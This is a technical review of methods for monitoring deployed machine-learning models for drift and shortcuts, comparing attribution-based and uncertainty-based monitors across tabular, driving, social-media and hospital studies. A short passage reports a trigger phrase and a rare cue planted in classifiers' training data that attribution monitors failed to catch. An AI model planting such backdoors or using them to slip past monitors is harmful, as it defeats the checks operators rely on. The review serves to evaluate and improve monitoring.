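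A monitor based on feature rankings would have missed the forest's decline on the synthetic data, where it lost 10 points of AUC while its top five features stayed in the same order and only one feature dropped out of its top ten. On the spending survey with uniform noise, the monitor would have given a false alarm for the forest, whose ranking changed although its performance barely did. It would also have missed a 6-point fall in the boosted trees' performance, since their top five features stayed the same.

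The averaging is a likelier cause of this result than the one Zafar and colleagues give. They attribute it to TreeSHAP explaining each prediction by perturbing the data around it and fitting a simple model there, but that is how LIME, another attribution method, works. TreeSHAP calculates its values from the structure of the trees. To see how averaging can hide a problem, suppose a software fault shuffles the ages among the lender's applicants. Each applicant's attribution for age is now wrong, but in a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, the collection of attributions is the same as before, and so is their average size. If age was also unrelated to the other features, the shuffled inputs have the same distribution as the old ones, and no label-free monitor can detect the fault.

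A ranking is a much cruder summary than the individual attributions that the explanation-shift detector uses. These experiments are therefore evidence against the common practice of watching a dashboard of the most important features, but they don't show how well the detector would have performed.

In a more troubling case from the same paper, the forest predicts reoffending from records of US defendants. After a strong shift in age and race, it wrongly flagged 70% of non-reoffenders in the protected group, up from 38%, and 36% in the privileged group, up from 10%. Accuracy fell by only about 4 points in each group. Age was not among the top five attributions before or after the shift, so an auditor reading that list would have seen no sign of the harm.

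A much simpler check, counting the people flagged in each group, would have revealed it without any labels about reoffending. For false alarms to rise that much while accuracy hardly falls, the model must be flagging far more people overall. If about half of the protected group reoffended, the share flagged rose by roughly 28 points.

As a remedy, Zafar and colleagues add a *surrogate*, a single decision tree trained to imitate the model's predictions, and refit it on the shifted data. They combine it with a drift test on the inputs, a performance estimate based on confidence, and TreeSHAP, and raise an alert if any of the four changes enough. In all 22 runs, the surrogate's feature ranking changed and the framework raised an alert. One run used a forest on German credit data whose AUC was 0.757 both before and after the shift. No run used undisturbed data, so the false-alarm rate is unknown,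 and Zafar and colleagues acknowledge the risk of too many alerts.

### Explanations after the alarm

Two other systems from 2026 use Shapley values to explain a change the operator already knows about. *DriftGuard* (Alam, Rahman and Sadeqa, 2026) monitors sales forecasts for Walmart. It raises an alarm when at least three of its four detectors signal drift. Three of the detectors compare forecasts with actual sales, so every alarm relies on labels, which a shop gets within a day. The system detected 97.8% of artificial shifts, after 4.2 days on average, with a false-positive rate of 3.2%.

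Alam and colleagues use Shapley values only after the alarm. For each feature, they subtract its average attribution in the stable period from its average after the shift, and they interpret a large increase as a sign that the feature is driving the larger errors. But these values explain the forecast rather than its error, so a feature's share can grow because demand really has changed. Loss attributions would be more suitable, and a retailer has the sales figures to compute them.

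Another limitation is that the method can attribute a shift only to features the model uses. One artificial shift is a recession that cuts demand by 20%. The model has no feature for recessions but uses recent sales, so the attributions would probably single out recent sales, which are a symptom of the recession. Alam and colleagues created every shift themselves and knew its cause, but they didn't score the method's diagnoses against the known causes.

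In *SHAPSHIFT*, Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026) explain why a model's average prediction has changed. They divide that change among shifts in the population, rather than dividing a single prediction among features. Suppose the lender's model approves 90% of employed applicants with high incomes, 50% of employed applicants with low incomes and 20% of the unemployed. If the share of applicants in work rises from 80% to 90%, and the share of employed applicants who have low incomes falls from 50% to 40%, the approval rate rises from 60% to 68.6%.

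If only employment changes, the rate rises by 5 points, and if only incomes change, it rises by 3.2. Employment adds 5.4 points if it changes after incomes, and incomes add 3.6 if they change after employment. Averaging over the two orders attributes 5.2 points to employment and 3.4 to incomes, which add up to the total rise of 8.6 points.

A decision tree provides such a list of subgroups automatically, because each split sends a measurable share of the cases reaching it to the left. For a forest, Bewley and colleagues analyse each tree and keep the one that leaves the least of the change unexplained. For a neural network, they grow a surrogate tree designed to keep the unexplained part small. Across 250 shifts between US states and years, the unexplained part averaged less than 6%. When they reweighted the data to change one subgroup's share at a time, the effects on the average prediction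 closely matched the Shapley values, with a median correlation above 0.998 for each type of model.

This is the strongest evidence here that an explanation of a shift can be faithful to the model, but its scope is narrow. The method explains changes in the average prediction, so it has nothing to explain when two changes cancel out. The explanation also depends on which tree the method selects, and another tree may account for the same change almost as well using different subgroups. An approval rate that rises because more applicants have jobs may be entirely correct, so the explanation can help the operator decide whether to investigate, but it doesn't estimate accuracy.

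### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Unlike drift, shortcuts are present from the start. A model may recognise arthritis by a hospital's tag on the X-ray and still score well in testing if the test images have the same tags. It then fails at another hospital. If explanations revealed the shortcut before then, the operator could prevent the failure.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by planting shortcuts in X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. They added a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, such as the hands of children before puberty. To check whether a model relied on the artefact, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes. They counted the model as a shortcut model if more than 85% of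 these images switched to the artefact's class, and as a sound one if fewer than 10% switched for every artefact and class.

The next experiments examined three kinds of explanation. Attribution maps colour the pixels that influenced a prediction. Concept activation measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user defines with example images. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

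For the maps, they used a similarity score on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays with four mapping methods:

| What they compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model's map of a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
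| Sound model's map of a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut model's map and sound model's map, untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

A user who suspects the tag and examines tagged images will see it highlighted. But the maps also highlight the tag for a sound model, only somewhat less. On the dog photographs, the sound models' maps scored between 0.73 and 0.81. These false indications could lead a developer to reject a good model. (Some of the highlighting may be genuine, because a sound model could still react slightly to the tag.)

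A user who doesn't suspect the tag may see only untagged images, and the maps for those images won't show it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown shortcut. None of the mapping methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the user knew about it.

Concept activation was better at avoiding false indications, and gave none for the sound models. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, but it missed the blur, and it can't detect a concept that nobody has defined. Training-point ranking also worked only for a user who knew which images to inspect.

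In the experiment, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Those who got no warning about shortcuts and no explanations gave the shortcut model a median of 4. With any of the three kinds of explanation, the median was 3, which is not a rejection. Among people who had been told about possible shortcuts, only those using concept activation rejected the model, with a median of 2.

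The unwarned group's ratings are slightly more favourable to explanations than the paper's conclusion is. When shown SmoothGrad maps or concept activation, this group gave the sound model a median rating of 4 and the shortcut model a median of 3, so the explanations may have made some of them more cautious about the shortcut model.

### A classifier in place of the user

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations do contain information about unknown shortcuts. They replaced the human user with a trained classifier. For each artefact, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean ones on images of simple shapes. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind. It then had to identify which kind of model had produced each single explanation from the remaining 60 models. The score is the classifier's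 accuracy, and guessing gives 0.5.

The table gives the range over three artefacts: a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. "Unrelated images" come from classes without the shortcut and don't contain the artefact.

| Explanation | Flat shapes, all images | Flat shapes, unrelated images | 3D shapes, all images | 3D shapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | 0.72–0.83 | 0.59–0.69 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
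| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.71–0.86 | 0.68–0.87 | 0.62–0.84 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.57–0.72 | 0.56–0.64 |

Every score is above chance. The maps of 3D shapes revealed the shortcut almost without error, even on unrelated images where a person sees nothing unusual.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the earlier similarity scores for lacking a baseline. On those scores, maps of pure random noise did nearly as well as ideal maps (0.965 and 1.000 on the test for a known artefact). The classifier separated the two clearly, at 0.51 and 0.82. Without a baseline, a similarity of 0.37 is hard to interpret, because two sound models trained from different starting values may also produce different maps. But the random-noise result may depend on the score's settings. Adebayo and colleagues measured a similarity below 0.001 between two random images. The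 score assumes a range of pixel values, and if that range is set far too wide, almost any two images are scored as similar.

The two papers measure different things. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether a person who has never heard of the artefact would notice the shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues asked whether the explanations differ in a way that a classifier can learn from 140 models with known answers. To train that classifier, someone has to plant the artefact, so they must already know what it is. The shortcut is "unknown" only in the sense that the image under inspection may not show it. A fairer test of the claim in their title would be to train the classifier on squares and stripes and then apply it to models with a different shortcut.

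It is also uncertain whether the classifier detects the shortcut itself. Cardozo and colleagues constructed ideal maps that highlight exactly what each model uses. On unrelated images these maps scored 0.49, as expected, because both kinds of model use the shape there. Real maps scored up to 1.00 on the same kind of image, so the classifier must be picking up some other difference between the networks, perhaps a general trace of training on altered images. Comparing the shortcut models with models trained on the same artefact spread evenly over all classes would help to settle this.

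Both findings can be true, and Cardozo and colleagues agree that people often can't see the information their classifier uses. The earlier result matters more to operators, because they don't have 100 copies of a deployed model with each possible shortcut. An operator who already suspects a particular artefact can test for it more directly, without explanations, by adding it to ordinary images and counting how many predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues used this check to sort their models in the first place.

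## Experiments that combine or compare the two signals

An operator with both signals could use uncertainty to trigger an alarm and attributions to find the cause, or combine them in one alarm. Either design is worth the extra work only if it works better than uncertainty alone. The experiments that come closest to testing this use tabular data, a simulated car and social media posts.

### An interval built from refitted models

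Mougan and Nielsen use uncertainty to trigger the alarm. Their monitor tracks the bootstrap prediction interval, which combines how much the refitted models disagree about a new case with how large their errors usually are.

The usual error is hard to estimate fairly. A refitted model's errors are too small on the houses in its own training sample. They are too large on the houses left out, because each refit sees only about 63% of the data. Mougan and Nielsen therefore mix the two, using a known correction called the 0.632+ bootstrap. The weight on the left-out errors is

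$$w = \frac{0.632}{1-0.368\,R}, \qquad R=\frac{E_{\text{out}}-E_{\text{in}}}{E_{\text{none}}-E_{\text{in}}}$$

E_in is the error on the houses used in the refit, and E_out is the error on those left out. E_none is the error that would result if each prediction were paired with the price of a random house. R measures overfitting. If the refit does equally well on both groups of houses, R is 0 and the weight is 0.632. If its predictions for left-out houses are no better than random pairing, R is 1 and the weight is 1.

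Suppose a refit is typically off by €10,000 on its own houses and €25,000 on the others, and random pairing gives €60,000. Then R = 15/50 = 0.3 and w = 0.632/0.8896 = 0.71. The mixed error is 0.71 × 25,000 + 0.29 × 10,000, or about €20,700. (R makes sense only if all three errors have the same units. The printed definitions square E_none and not the others.)

For a new house, the method takes the difference between each refit's prediction and the refits' average prediction, then adds the error term. Adding the 5th and 95th percentiles of these sums to the deployed model's prediction gives a 90% interval. If the percentiles are −€35,000 and +€40,000 and the prediction is €300,000, the interval is €265,000 to €340,000. Of the two terms, only the disagreement between refits varies from house to house. In their timing tests, Mougan and Nielsen set the number of refits to the square root of the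 number of rows, or 100 refits for 10,000 rows.

### A shift made by sorting

Testing such a monitor requires shifted data with correct labels. To get this, Mougan and Nielsen sort a dataset by one feature, cut it into thirds and train the model on the middle third only. They then slide a window of fifty rows over the whole dataset and compare the monitor's output in each window with the model's mean squared error there. With living area as the feature, the model is trained on medium-sized houses and also tested on small and large ones, all with their real prices. Adding 100 square metres to every house in the data would make the price labels wrong, because a larger house would have sold for a different price.

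They repeated this for each feature of eight public datasets. To compare monitors that use different units, they standardised every series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A monitor's score is the average absolute gap between its standardised output and the standardised error, so lower is better. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of these scores over the datasets.

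| Monitor | Linear regression | Poisson regression | Decision tree | Random forest | Gradient boosting | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap interval | 0.71 ± 0.14 | 0.79 ± 0.14 | 0.49 ± 0.10 | 0.74 ± 0.18 | 0.58 ± 0.23 | 0.68 ± 0.38 |
| MAPIE interval | 0.77 ± 0.10 | 0.83 ± 0.18 | 0.60 ± 0.15 | 0.86 ± 0.15 | 0.73 ± 0.18 | 0.74 ± 0.38 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov, inputs | 0.81 ± 0.10 | 0.94 ± 0.20 | 0.52 ± 0.12 | 0.50 ± 0.12 | 0.61 ± 0.19 | 0.72 ± 0.22 |
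| Kolmogorov-Smirnov, predictions | 0.86 ± 0.13 | 1.00 ± 0.15 | 0.80 ± 0.14 | 0.73 ± 0.18 | 0.75 ± 0.20 | 0.74 ± 0.22 |
| PSI | 0.87 ± 0.08 | 0.93 ± 0.08 | 0.97 ± 0.10 | 0.95 ± 0.08 | 0.95 ± 0.08 | 0.84 ± 0.16 |

(MAPIE is a software library whose intervals come from models that each leave out part of the training data.)

The bootstrap interval has the best score for five of the six types of model. For random forests it comes third, with 0.74 against 0.50 for the input test, though Mougan and Nielsen describe this result as "on par". A random forest already averages many trees grown on bootstrap samples, so refitted forests probably disagree little even where they are all wrong. Averaged over the six types of model, the two monitors score 0.67 and 0.68.

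The lead over the input test is 0.03 for both decision trees and gradient boosting, much smaller than the spread between datasets. Every monitor ran on the same eight datasets, so the lead could still be consistent across them, but Mougan and Nielsen report no paired test for these scores.

The scores can be roughly converted to correlations. If two standardised series are normally distributed with correlation r, their average gap is 2√((1 − r)/π), so a score of 0.49 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81, and 0.71 to about 0.60. A flat line, which contains no information, would score about 0.80. These figures are rough because the scores cover only the outer thirds of the data and real errors aren't normal. Still, they suggest that the intervals followed the error well for decision trees and hardly at all for Poisson regression.

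The input test was probably a weak baseline. If it runs on the sorted feature, its statistic is already at its maximum of 1 for almost every window outside the middle third, because all the values there fall outside the training range, so it can't rise as the houses get larger and the errors grow. An interval can keep widening, but this brought little advantage on real data.

Standardising the two series removes the size of their changes, which an operator would need to know. If the average interval widens from €50,000 to €51,000 while the error grows fivefold, the monitor can still get a perfect score, as long as both series have the same shape. The test therefore doesn't show where to set an alarm threshold or how much error a wider interval implies. Mougan and Nielsen say the input tests produce too many false positives, but they give no false-alarm rates for any monitor.

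### Explaining the uncertainty

A wide interval doesn't show which feature made it wide. Mougan and Nielsen therefore train a second model to predict the uncertainty from the features, and compute Shapley values for that model. Each value measures how far a feature moves the predicted uncertainty above or below its average, rather than the feature's effect on the predicted price.

They tried this on the shifted house prices described earlier, with a neural network as the deployed model. Gradient-boosted trees trained to predict the network's uncertainty explained 94% of the variation. The trees' Shapley values were large for living area and basement area but small for the column of random noise, whereas the input tests had flagged all three.

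The experimenters knew the right answer in advance because they had picked two of the features most correlated with price and only one irrelevant feature. They had also given a good reason for not shifting features by hand when they designed the sorting test. The shifted houses had no correct prices, so there is no evidence that the network's errors rose or that living area and basement area caused the rise.

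According to the method's description, the second model is trained only on the shifted data, where every house has been shifted by the same amount. Its Shapley values can explain why one shifted house has a wider interval than another. But the operator wants to know why intervals are wider than last year, and to explain that, the second model has to be trained on old and new houses together.

A feature that doesn't affect the target can still add to a model's uncertainty, even though an ideal attribution would give it no credit. An example is a linear regression on n rows with independent, standardized features and constant noise σ. When the model is refitted on bootstrap samples, the slope for each feature varies by about σ/√n, whether or not the feature affects the target. Moving a useless feature by five standard deviations therefore adds as much disagreement among the refitted models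 as moving a useful one by the same amount.

This makes one of Mougan and Nielsen's examples puzzling. They fitted a linear regression to a target equal to x₁² + x₂ plus noise, with a third feature that had no effect on the target, and then raised all three features by 10. The second model gave them weights of 0.035, 0.005 and 0.0005. The large weight on x₁ makes sense, because a straight line extrapolates a square badly. But x₂ and the unused feature should have contributed about equally to the disagreement, and their weights differ tenfold. Since all three features moved together, the second model could not learn from the jump in uncertainty which one caused it, and much of the split may be due to chance.

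### Heatmaps against uncertainty in a simulated car

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compares monitors that use uncertainty with monitors that use explanations to predict when a self-driving car will leave the road. In the experiments, a neural network steered a car around a simulated track using camera images. The uncertainty score was the variance of the steering angles predicted by an ensemble of networks or by repeated passes through one network with dropout.

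*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) introduced the explanation-based monitor in this comparison. The monitor computes an attention map, a heatmap of the parts of the image that influence the steering, and reduces it to a single score. The version that Grewal and colleagues tested scores how fast the map changes. They also tested SelfOracle, from *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), which checks the images without examining the steering network. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. After training on ordinary driving images, the autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly, so SelfOracle raises an alarm when the rebuilding error is large.

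The recordings covered over 70 drives with 265 failures. In some drives, a steering network trained in sunshine drove in rain, fog, snow or darkness. In others, the weather was sunny but the experimenters had deliberately added flaws to the network. The table averages the results over severe weather, milder weather and flawed networks.

| Monitor | Failures predicted 1 / 2 / 3 seconds ahead | Share of alarms that were right | Time per image |
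|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% / 97% / 84% | 78% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 10 | 100% / 98% / 88% | 79% | under 5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% / 99% / 84% | 96% | 17.7 ms |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 98% / 95% / 83% | 37% | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 94% / 79% / 64% | 60% | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 93% / 89% / 82% | 24% | 105 times the ensembles' |

At 30 miles an hour, the car covers about 40 metres in three seconds. Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work in the same simulator that found three seconds was enough time to prevent a failure.

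The heatmaps predicted nearly as many failures as the ensembles, but they gave about three false alarms for every correct one, while an ensemble of ten gave about one for every four correct ones. When the steering network was flawed, the heatmap monitor ThirdEye and this ensemble each caught 95% of failures on average, and SelfOracle, which looks only for unfamiliar images, caught 57%. The weather in those drives was normal, so SelfOracle had less to detect. The heatmaps therefore caught failures that a check on the inputs missed, but so did the ensemble, which gave no false alarms in those drives, while ThirdEye gave more than one for every correct alarm.

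The ensembles were less reliable in severe weather. Ensembles of five and ten networks predicted every failure, but only 42% of their alarms were correct. An ensemble of fifty gave no false alarms. The abstract's claim that ensembles detect most failures "without any false alarms" therefore doesn't hold for the smaller ensembles in snow or darkness.

Part of the difference in false alarms comes from the thresholds. Grewal and colleagues fitted a curve to each monitor's scores in ordinary driving and set the threshold so that a chosen share of those scores would exceed it. They then reported each monitor's results at the threshold that worked best on the recorded failures, whereas an operator would have to choose a threshold before seeing the failures. The share was 0.1% for the ensembles, 1% for dropout and SelfOracle, and 5% for ThirdEye. If a score covers one second of driving, an uneventful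 sunny drive would produce a false alarm about every 17 minutes, every 100 seconds and every 20 seconds, respectively.

The false-alarm rate during the other drives is unknown, because the share of alarms that were correct also depends on how many safe stretches the test included. The description of the experiment is also inconsistent, counting false alarms on normal drives in one place and attributing the low figures to abnormal conditions in another.

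The method for computing heatmaps is slow. If the factor of 105 refers to the smallest ensemble, ThirdEye takes about a quarter of a second per image, during which the car travels 3.5 metres. All these timings are for an ordinary processor without a graphics card. The ensemble of fifty used 1.4 gigabytes of memory, ThirdEye used 7.3 and SelfOracle used 27.6.

Small changes in the test changed the results considerably. Stocco and colleagues reported that ThirdEye predicted 98% of failures up to three seconds ahead, but in the later comparison by Grewal and colleagues, it predicted 82% at three seconds. The later study measured time using each recording's actual frame rate, whereas the earlier work used a fixed 15 frames. Grewal and colleagues acknowledge that this changed the scores of both older monitors.

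A more serious doubt is that the ensembles that produced the uncertainty scores appear not to have been steering the car. The recorded drives came from earlier work, while Grewal and colleagues trained new networks for their ensembles and kept only those that drove well. In the drives with a flawed network, a sound ensemble scored images from a car that the flawed network had already sent off course. In real use, all the members of an ensemble might learn the same flaw from the training data and agree on the wrong steering angle.

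Grewal and colleagues did not test uncertainty and heatmaps together. They expected that adding ThirdEye to dropout would bring no gain over ensembles, because the combination needs more computation. The extra computation is a reason not to combine them, but it doesn't show whether the combination would catch more failures.

### Three signals in one monitor

In August 2026, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, proposed a monitor that does combine them. It adds up three numbers, with weights fixed before deployment:

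- *input drift*, from a classifier that tries to tell new inputs from old ones
- *attribution stability*, the distance between the model's current attribution profile and a reference profile
- *uncertainty*, one minus the top-class confidence, averaged over the new inputs

The test used two models that predict how popular a text will be. One was trained on January 2026 messages from Russian war channels on Telegram to predict which messages readers would forward widely. The other was trained on 2019 Reddit posts about climate to predict which posts would get many votes. The table shows the uncertainty signal alone, with the error rate measured later from the labels.

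| Telegram, 2026 | Uncertainty | Error | Reddit | Uncertainty | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.212 | 0.134 | 2019 | 0.241 | 0.153 |
| February | 0.232 | 0.240 | 2020 | 0.255 | 0.286 |
| March | 0.247 | 0.275 | 2021 | 0.263 | 0.318 |
| April | 0.242 | 0.309 | 2022 | 0.268 | 0.339 |
| May | 0.242 | 0.346 | 2023 | 0.268 | 0.345 |

The rank correlation between uncertainty and error is 0.60 for Telegram and 0.90 for Reddit. The main text gives these figures for the combined monitor, but the supplement gives them for uncertainty alone. Both correlations are weak evidence because they are based on only five periods. Of the 120 possible orderings, 21 give a correlation of at least 0.60, and 5 give at least 0.90.

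On Telegram, the error rose from 30.9% in April to 34.6% in May while uncertainty stayed at 0.242. The published correlations imply that, before rounding, uncertainty fell slightly in the last period of each dataset. An operator watching uncertainty would have concluded that the model's performance had stopped declining.

The levels are even less informative than the order. One minus the mean confidence is an estimate of the error rate. On Telegram, this estimate rose from 21% in January to 24% in May, while the true error rose from 13% to 35%. The model therefore went from underconfident to overconfident. The signal also changes at the same time as the error. The operator can use it without waiting for labels, but it doesn't predict next month's errors, although the paper's word "anticipates" suggests that it does.

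Even the correlations may be too high, because the error rate for the first period may be too low. Shakhovska and colleagues also had each model output a set of possible answers, calibrated on separate data from the first period to contain the right one 90% of the time. On other data from that period, about 90% of the sets should contain the right answer, however much training data the model had. On Telegram the share rose from 90.6% with 300 training messages to 95.3% with 4,000, and the Reddit figures are almost the same. One would expect this rise if some of the test messages had also been in the training set, and that overlap would lower the first period's error rate. Over the other four periods, the correlations are 0.20 for Telegram and 0.80 for Reddit.

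The attributions could not have improved on this, because new messages can't affect their stability figure. The figure comes from the model's weights, which don't change after training. For a model trained on 4,000 Telegram messages, it is 0.128 in every month from January to May. It varies only between models, rising to 0.33 for one trained on 300 messages.

Input drift peaked in March at 0.746 and fell to 0.572 in May. Ranking the five months by drift gives the same order as ranking them by uncertainty, so any sum of the two with positive weights would keep that order and again have a correlation of 0.60 with the error.

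Shakhovska and colleagues report that explanations add information. On Reddit, the measures based on predictions accounted for 57% of the variation in error, and adding attribution stability raised this to 67%. On Telegram, it rose from 74.8% to 75.5%. This analysis appears to include models with different amounts of training data, and the stability figure mostly reflects that amount, so the analysis shows that models trained on less data make more errors, which a developer knows before release. The prediction measure also seems to be how often the answer sets contained the right label, which an operator can't compute without labels.

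Shakhovska and colleagues also used the monitor to choose which messages to pass to a person. When the model answered only the 70% of Telegram messages with the lowest estimated risk, its error fell from 29% to 23%. On Reddit, it fell from 32% to 27%. Drift and stability each have one value for a whole month, so only uncertainty affects which messages within that month are passed to a person. The researchers don't compare the result with plain softmax confidence.

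Combining confidence with *drift* had a clearer benefit in an experiment that used no attributions. A system for Reddit posts averaged two classifiers, one using the text and the other using data about the author and community. With corrupted text features, the system's error was 45%. Giving more weight to the more confident classifier didn't help, because the text classifier's confidence stayed high. Reducing the weight of a classifier whose inputs had drifted lowered the error to 31%, but on clean data the same rule raised it from 22.7% to 25.4%.

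### A cue that the test data never contain

Shakhovska and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to look beyond predictions. Suppose two lending models are identical except that one adds a large bonus whenever a referral code field is filled in. If that field is empty in all the test data, both models make the same predictions with the same confidence, so no measure of accuracy or calibration on those data can distinguish them. When applicants start using the codes after release, the model with the bonus becomes less accurate. In a simulation of this kind, both models had an accuracy of 82% before release, and the altered one fell to 41% afterwards.

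The bonus is visible in the model's weights, but Shapley values computed on the test data can't reveal it. The field always equals its average in that data, so its Shapley value is zero. The proof assumes an explanation that measures how the score would respond if the field changed, which many attribution monitors don't measure.

Shakhovska and colleagues planted a trigger phrase in the training data of a small language model used as a classifier. The phrase then changed the model's answer in up to 100% of the messages it was added to. Attributions computed on texts without the phrase didn't reveal it, and the researchers report this as a limit of their method.

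Planting a rare cue in the Telegram classifier's training messages gave a more favourable result. As more messages contained the cue, the success rate of attacks that used it rose from 28% to 88%. The answer sets still contained the right label about 90% of the time, and accuracy on data that included the cue improved. The attribution profile's distance rose from 0.098 to 0.177, but the paper sets its alarm limit at 0.20, so even the strongest attack would not have triggered an alarm. An ordinary model trained on 2,400 clean messages has a slightly larger distance, 0.18.

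### Detection or diagnosis

None of these experiments shows that adding attributions to an uncertainty monitor helps it detect more failures of a deployed model. The missing test would run the monitor on a data stream with known failures, with and without an attribution signal, and compare the number of failures caught at the same false-alarm rate. The explanation-shift detector would suit this test better than a profile of fixed weights because it reacts to new inputs. For now, an operator with a limited budget has more reason to spend it on a few extra ensemble members than on heatmaps.

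Diagnosis is a more promising use. Suppose the lender's intervals suddenly widen, and a second model attributes most of the widening to debt. The lender might then find that one branch has started to report debts in another currency. Even an imperfect list of possible causes would save time if it were better than the one from the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. To check that, one team could alter one of fifty features while features that don't help prediction also shift, and another team could try to identify the altered one. The house-price demonstration used three features and did not separate these roles.

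Monitoring a model by explaining changes in its uncertainty also depends on uncertainty rising when errors do. Between April and May, the Telegram model's error rate rose by almost four points while its uncertainty stayed flat, so a second model trained to explain the change in uncertainty would have had no change to explain.

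## Retrospective studies on hospital data

In a retrospective study, researchers replay old records in order, as if the model had been running at the time. The outcomes are already known, so they can check a monitor against real faults without waiting for labels. Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M partly this way, on records from seven hospitals. Two other hospital studies examine more closely what a monitor detects, one using attributions and the other an ensemble.

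### Attributing the error to features

*Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, preprint 2019, journal version 2020) studied a model that predicts how long a patient will spend in the operating room, which hospitals can use to schedule surgery. The records covered 147,000 procedures at two large hospitals between 2012 and 2016, with 2,185 features known before each operation. Lundberg and colleagues trained boosted decision trees on the first year of data and ran them on the next three.

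Their monitor uses loss attributions, which divide the model's error among the features. To calculate them for a procedure x, the method compares it with a reference procedure x′ and finds each feature's ordinary Shapley value Sⱼ, its share of the difference between the two predictions. It then rescales these shares:

$$\text{loss share}_j = S_j \times \frac{L(f(x)) - L(f(x'))}{f(x) - f(x')}$$

L is the error a prediction would have, given the true duration of x. The method repeats this for 200 reference procedures and averages the results. A feature's loss share is negative if the feature reduced the error and positive if it increased the error.

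Suppose the reference prediction is 100 minutes. The model adds 20 minutes for room 6, subtracts 20 for room 13 and adds 10 for the type of operation. The table shows three procedures and uses squared error as the loss.

| Procedure | Prediction | True duration | Loss, reference → prediction | Share of room | Share of type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In room 6 | 130 | 130 | 900 → 0 | −600 | −300 |
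| In room 13 | 90 | 90 | 100 → 0 | −200 | +100 |
| In room 13, recorded as room 6 | 130 | 90 | 100 → 1,600 | +1,000 | +500 |

The operation type is recorded correctly in all three rows, but its share of the error rises to +500 in the last one. The formula divides the error in proportion to how far each feature moved the prediction, so when the room number is wrong, it assigns part of the resulting error to the other features. The loss attributions for a single procedure therefore can't identify the faulty feature, but averages over many procedures can, because the operation type still improves predictions in all the other rooms, while the room number is wrong for every procedure in these two.

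### Three faults in the operating-room records

To imitate a common software fault, Lundberg and colleagues swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 in the last third of the data. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the curve of loss attributions for room 6 moved clearly from negative to positive where the swap began.

The fault was hard to see in the overall error because the two rooms handled only a small fraction of the procedures. If they handled 4%, for example, and the swap raised their average squared error by half, the overall error would rise by only 2%. Tests of single features would probably miss the swap too because, as Lundberg and colleagues point out, exchanging the names of two equally busy rooms leaves the feature statistics unchanged. A test of several features together might still detect the swap if, say, hip replacements suddenly appeared to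 move from one room to the other.

The comparison left out an obvious alternative, the average error in each room, which uses the same labels and would probably have shown the swap as well. The advantage of loss attributions is that they help to show whether a room's error rose because surgeons started doing less predictable operations there or because the room number became misleading.

The same curves revealed two problems that nobody had planted. Soon after the simulated release, the loss attributions for general anaesthesia spiked. Lundberg and colleagues traced the spike to a temporary configuration fault at one hospital, which stopped the record system from filling in the type of anaesthesia when staff completed the note on starting general anaesthesia. A weekly count of blank fields could have caught this without labels, although it wouldn't have shown whether the blanks affected the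 predictions.

The second problem was a real change in medical practice. One feature records whether the patient is having an *ablation* for atrial fibrillation, a procedure in which doctors use a catheter to destroy small areas of heart tissue that disturb the heartbeat. This feature reduced the model's error at first but was increasing it by the end of the period. The hospital had begun to use a faster freezing catheter, older catheters had improved, and specialised technicians had shortened the preparation. Ablations therefore took less time than they had in the model's training data.

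This is a concept shift, because the same recorded procedure now had a different duration. If the mix of patients and procedures had stayed the same, no label-free monitor could have detected it. The evidence for the trend is strong. A comparison of early and late ablations gave a p-value of 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is still about 10⁻¹⁵ after multiplying by 2,185 to correct for selecting one feature from that many.

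The study shows that loss attributions can reveal faults, but not how often they do. Lundberg and colleagues planted only one fault, and they did not set an alarm threshold or measure detection or false-alarm rates. With 2,185 curves, a 5% false-alarm rate per curve would produce about 109 false alarms. The method also needs labels, which here are available as soon as each operation ends.

In a second test, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, trained a model on US health surveys from 1999 to 2008 to predict who would die. They then changed the recorded weights from kilograms to pounds in the surveys from 2011 to 2014, so that a person of 70 kilograms appeared to weigh 154. The loss attributions for weight showed the fault clearly among people who died, but not among survivors. The model associated higher weight with a lower risk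 of death, so the false weights made it more confident, correctly, that the survivors would live. An average over everyone could hide such a fault, because the error rises for people who died and falls for survivors.

### Five models checking a brain-scan detector

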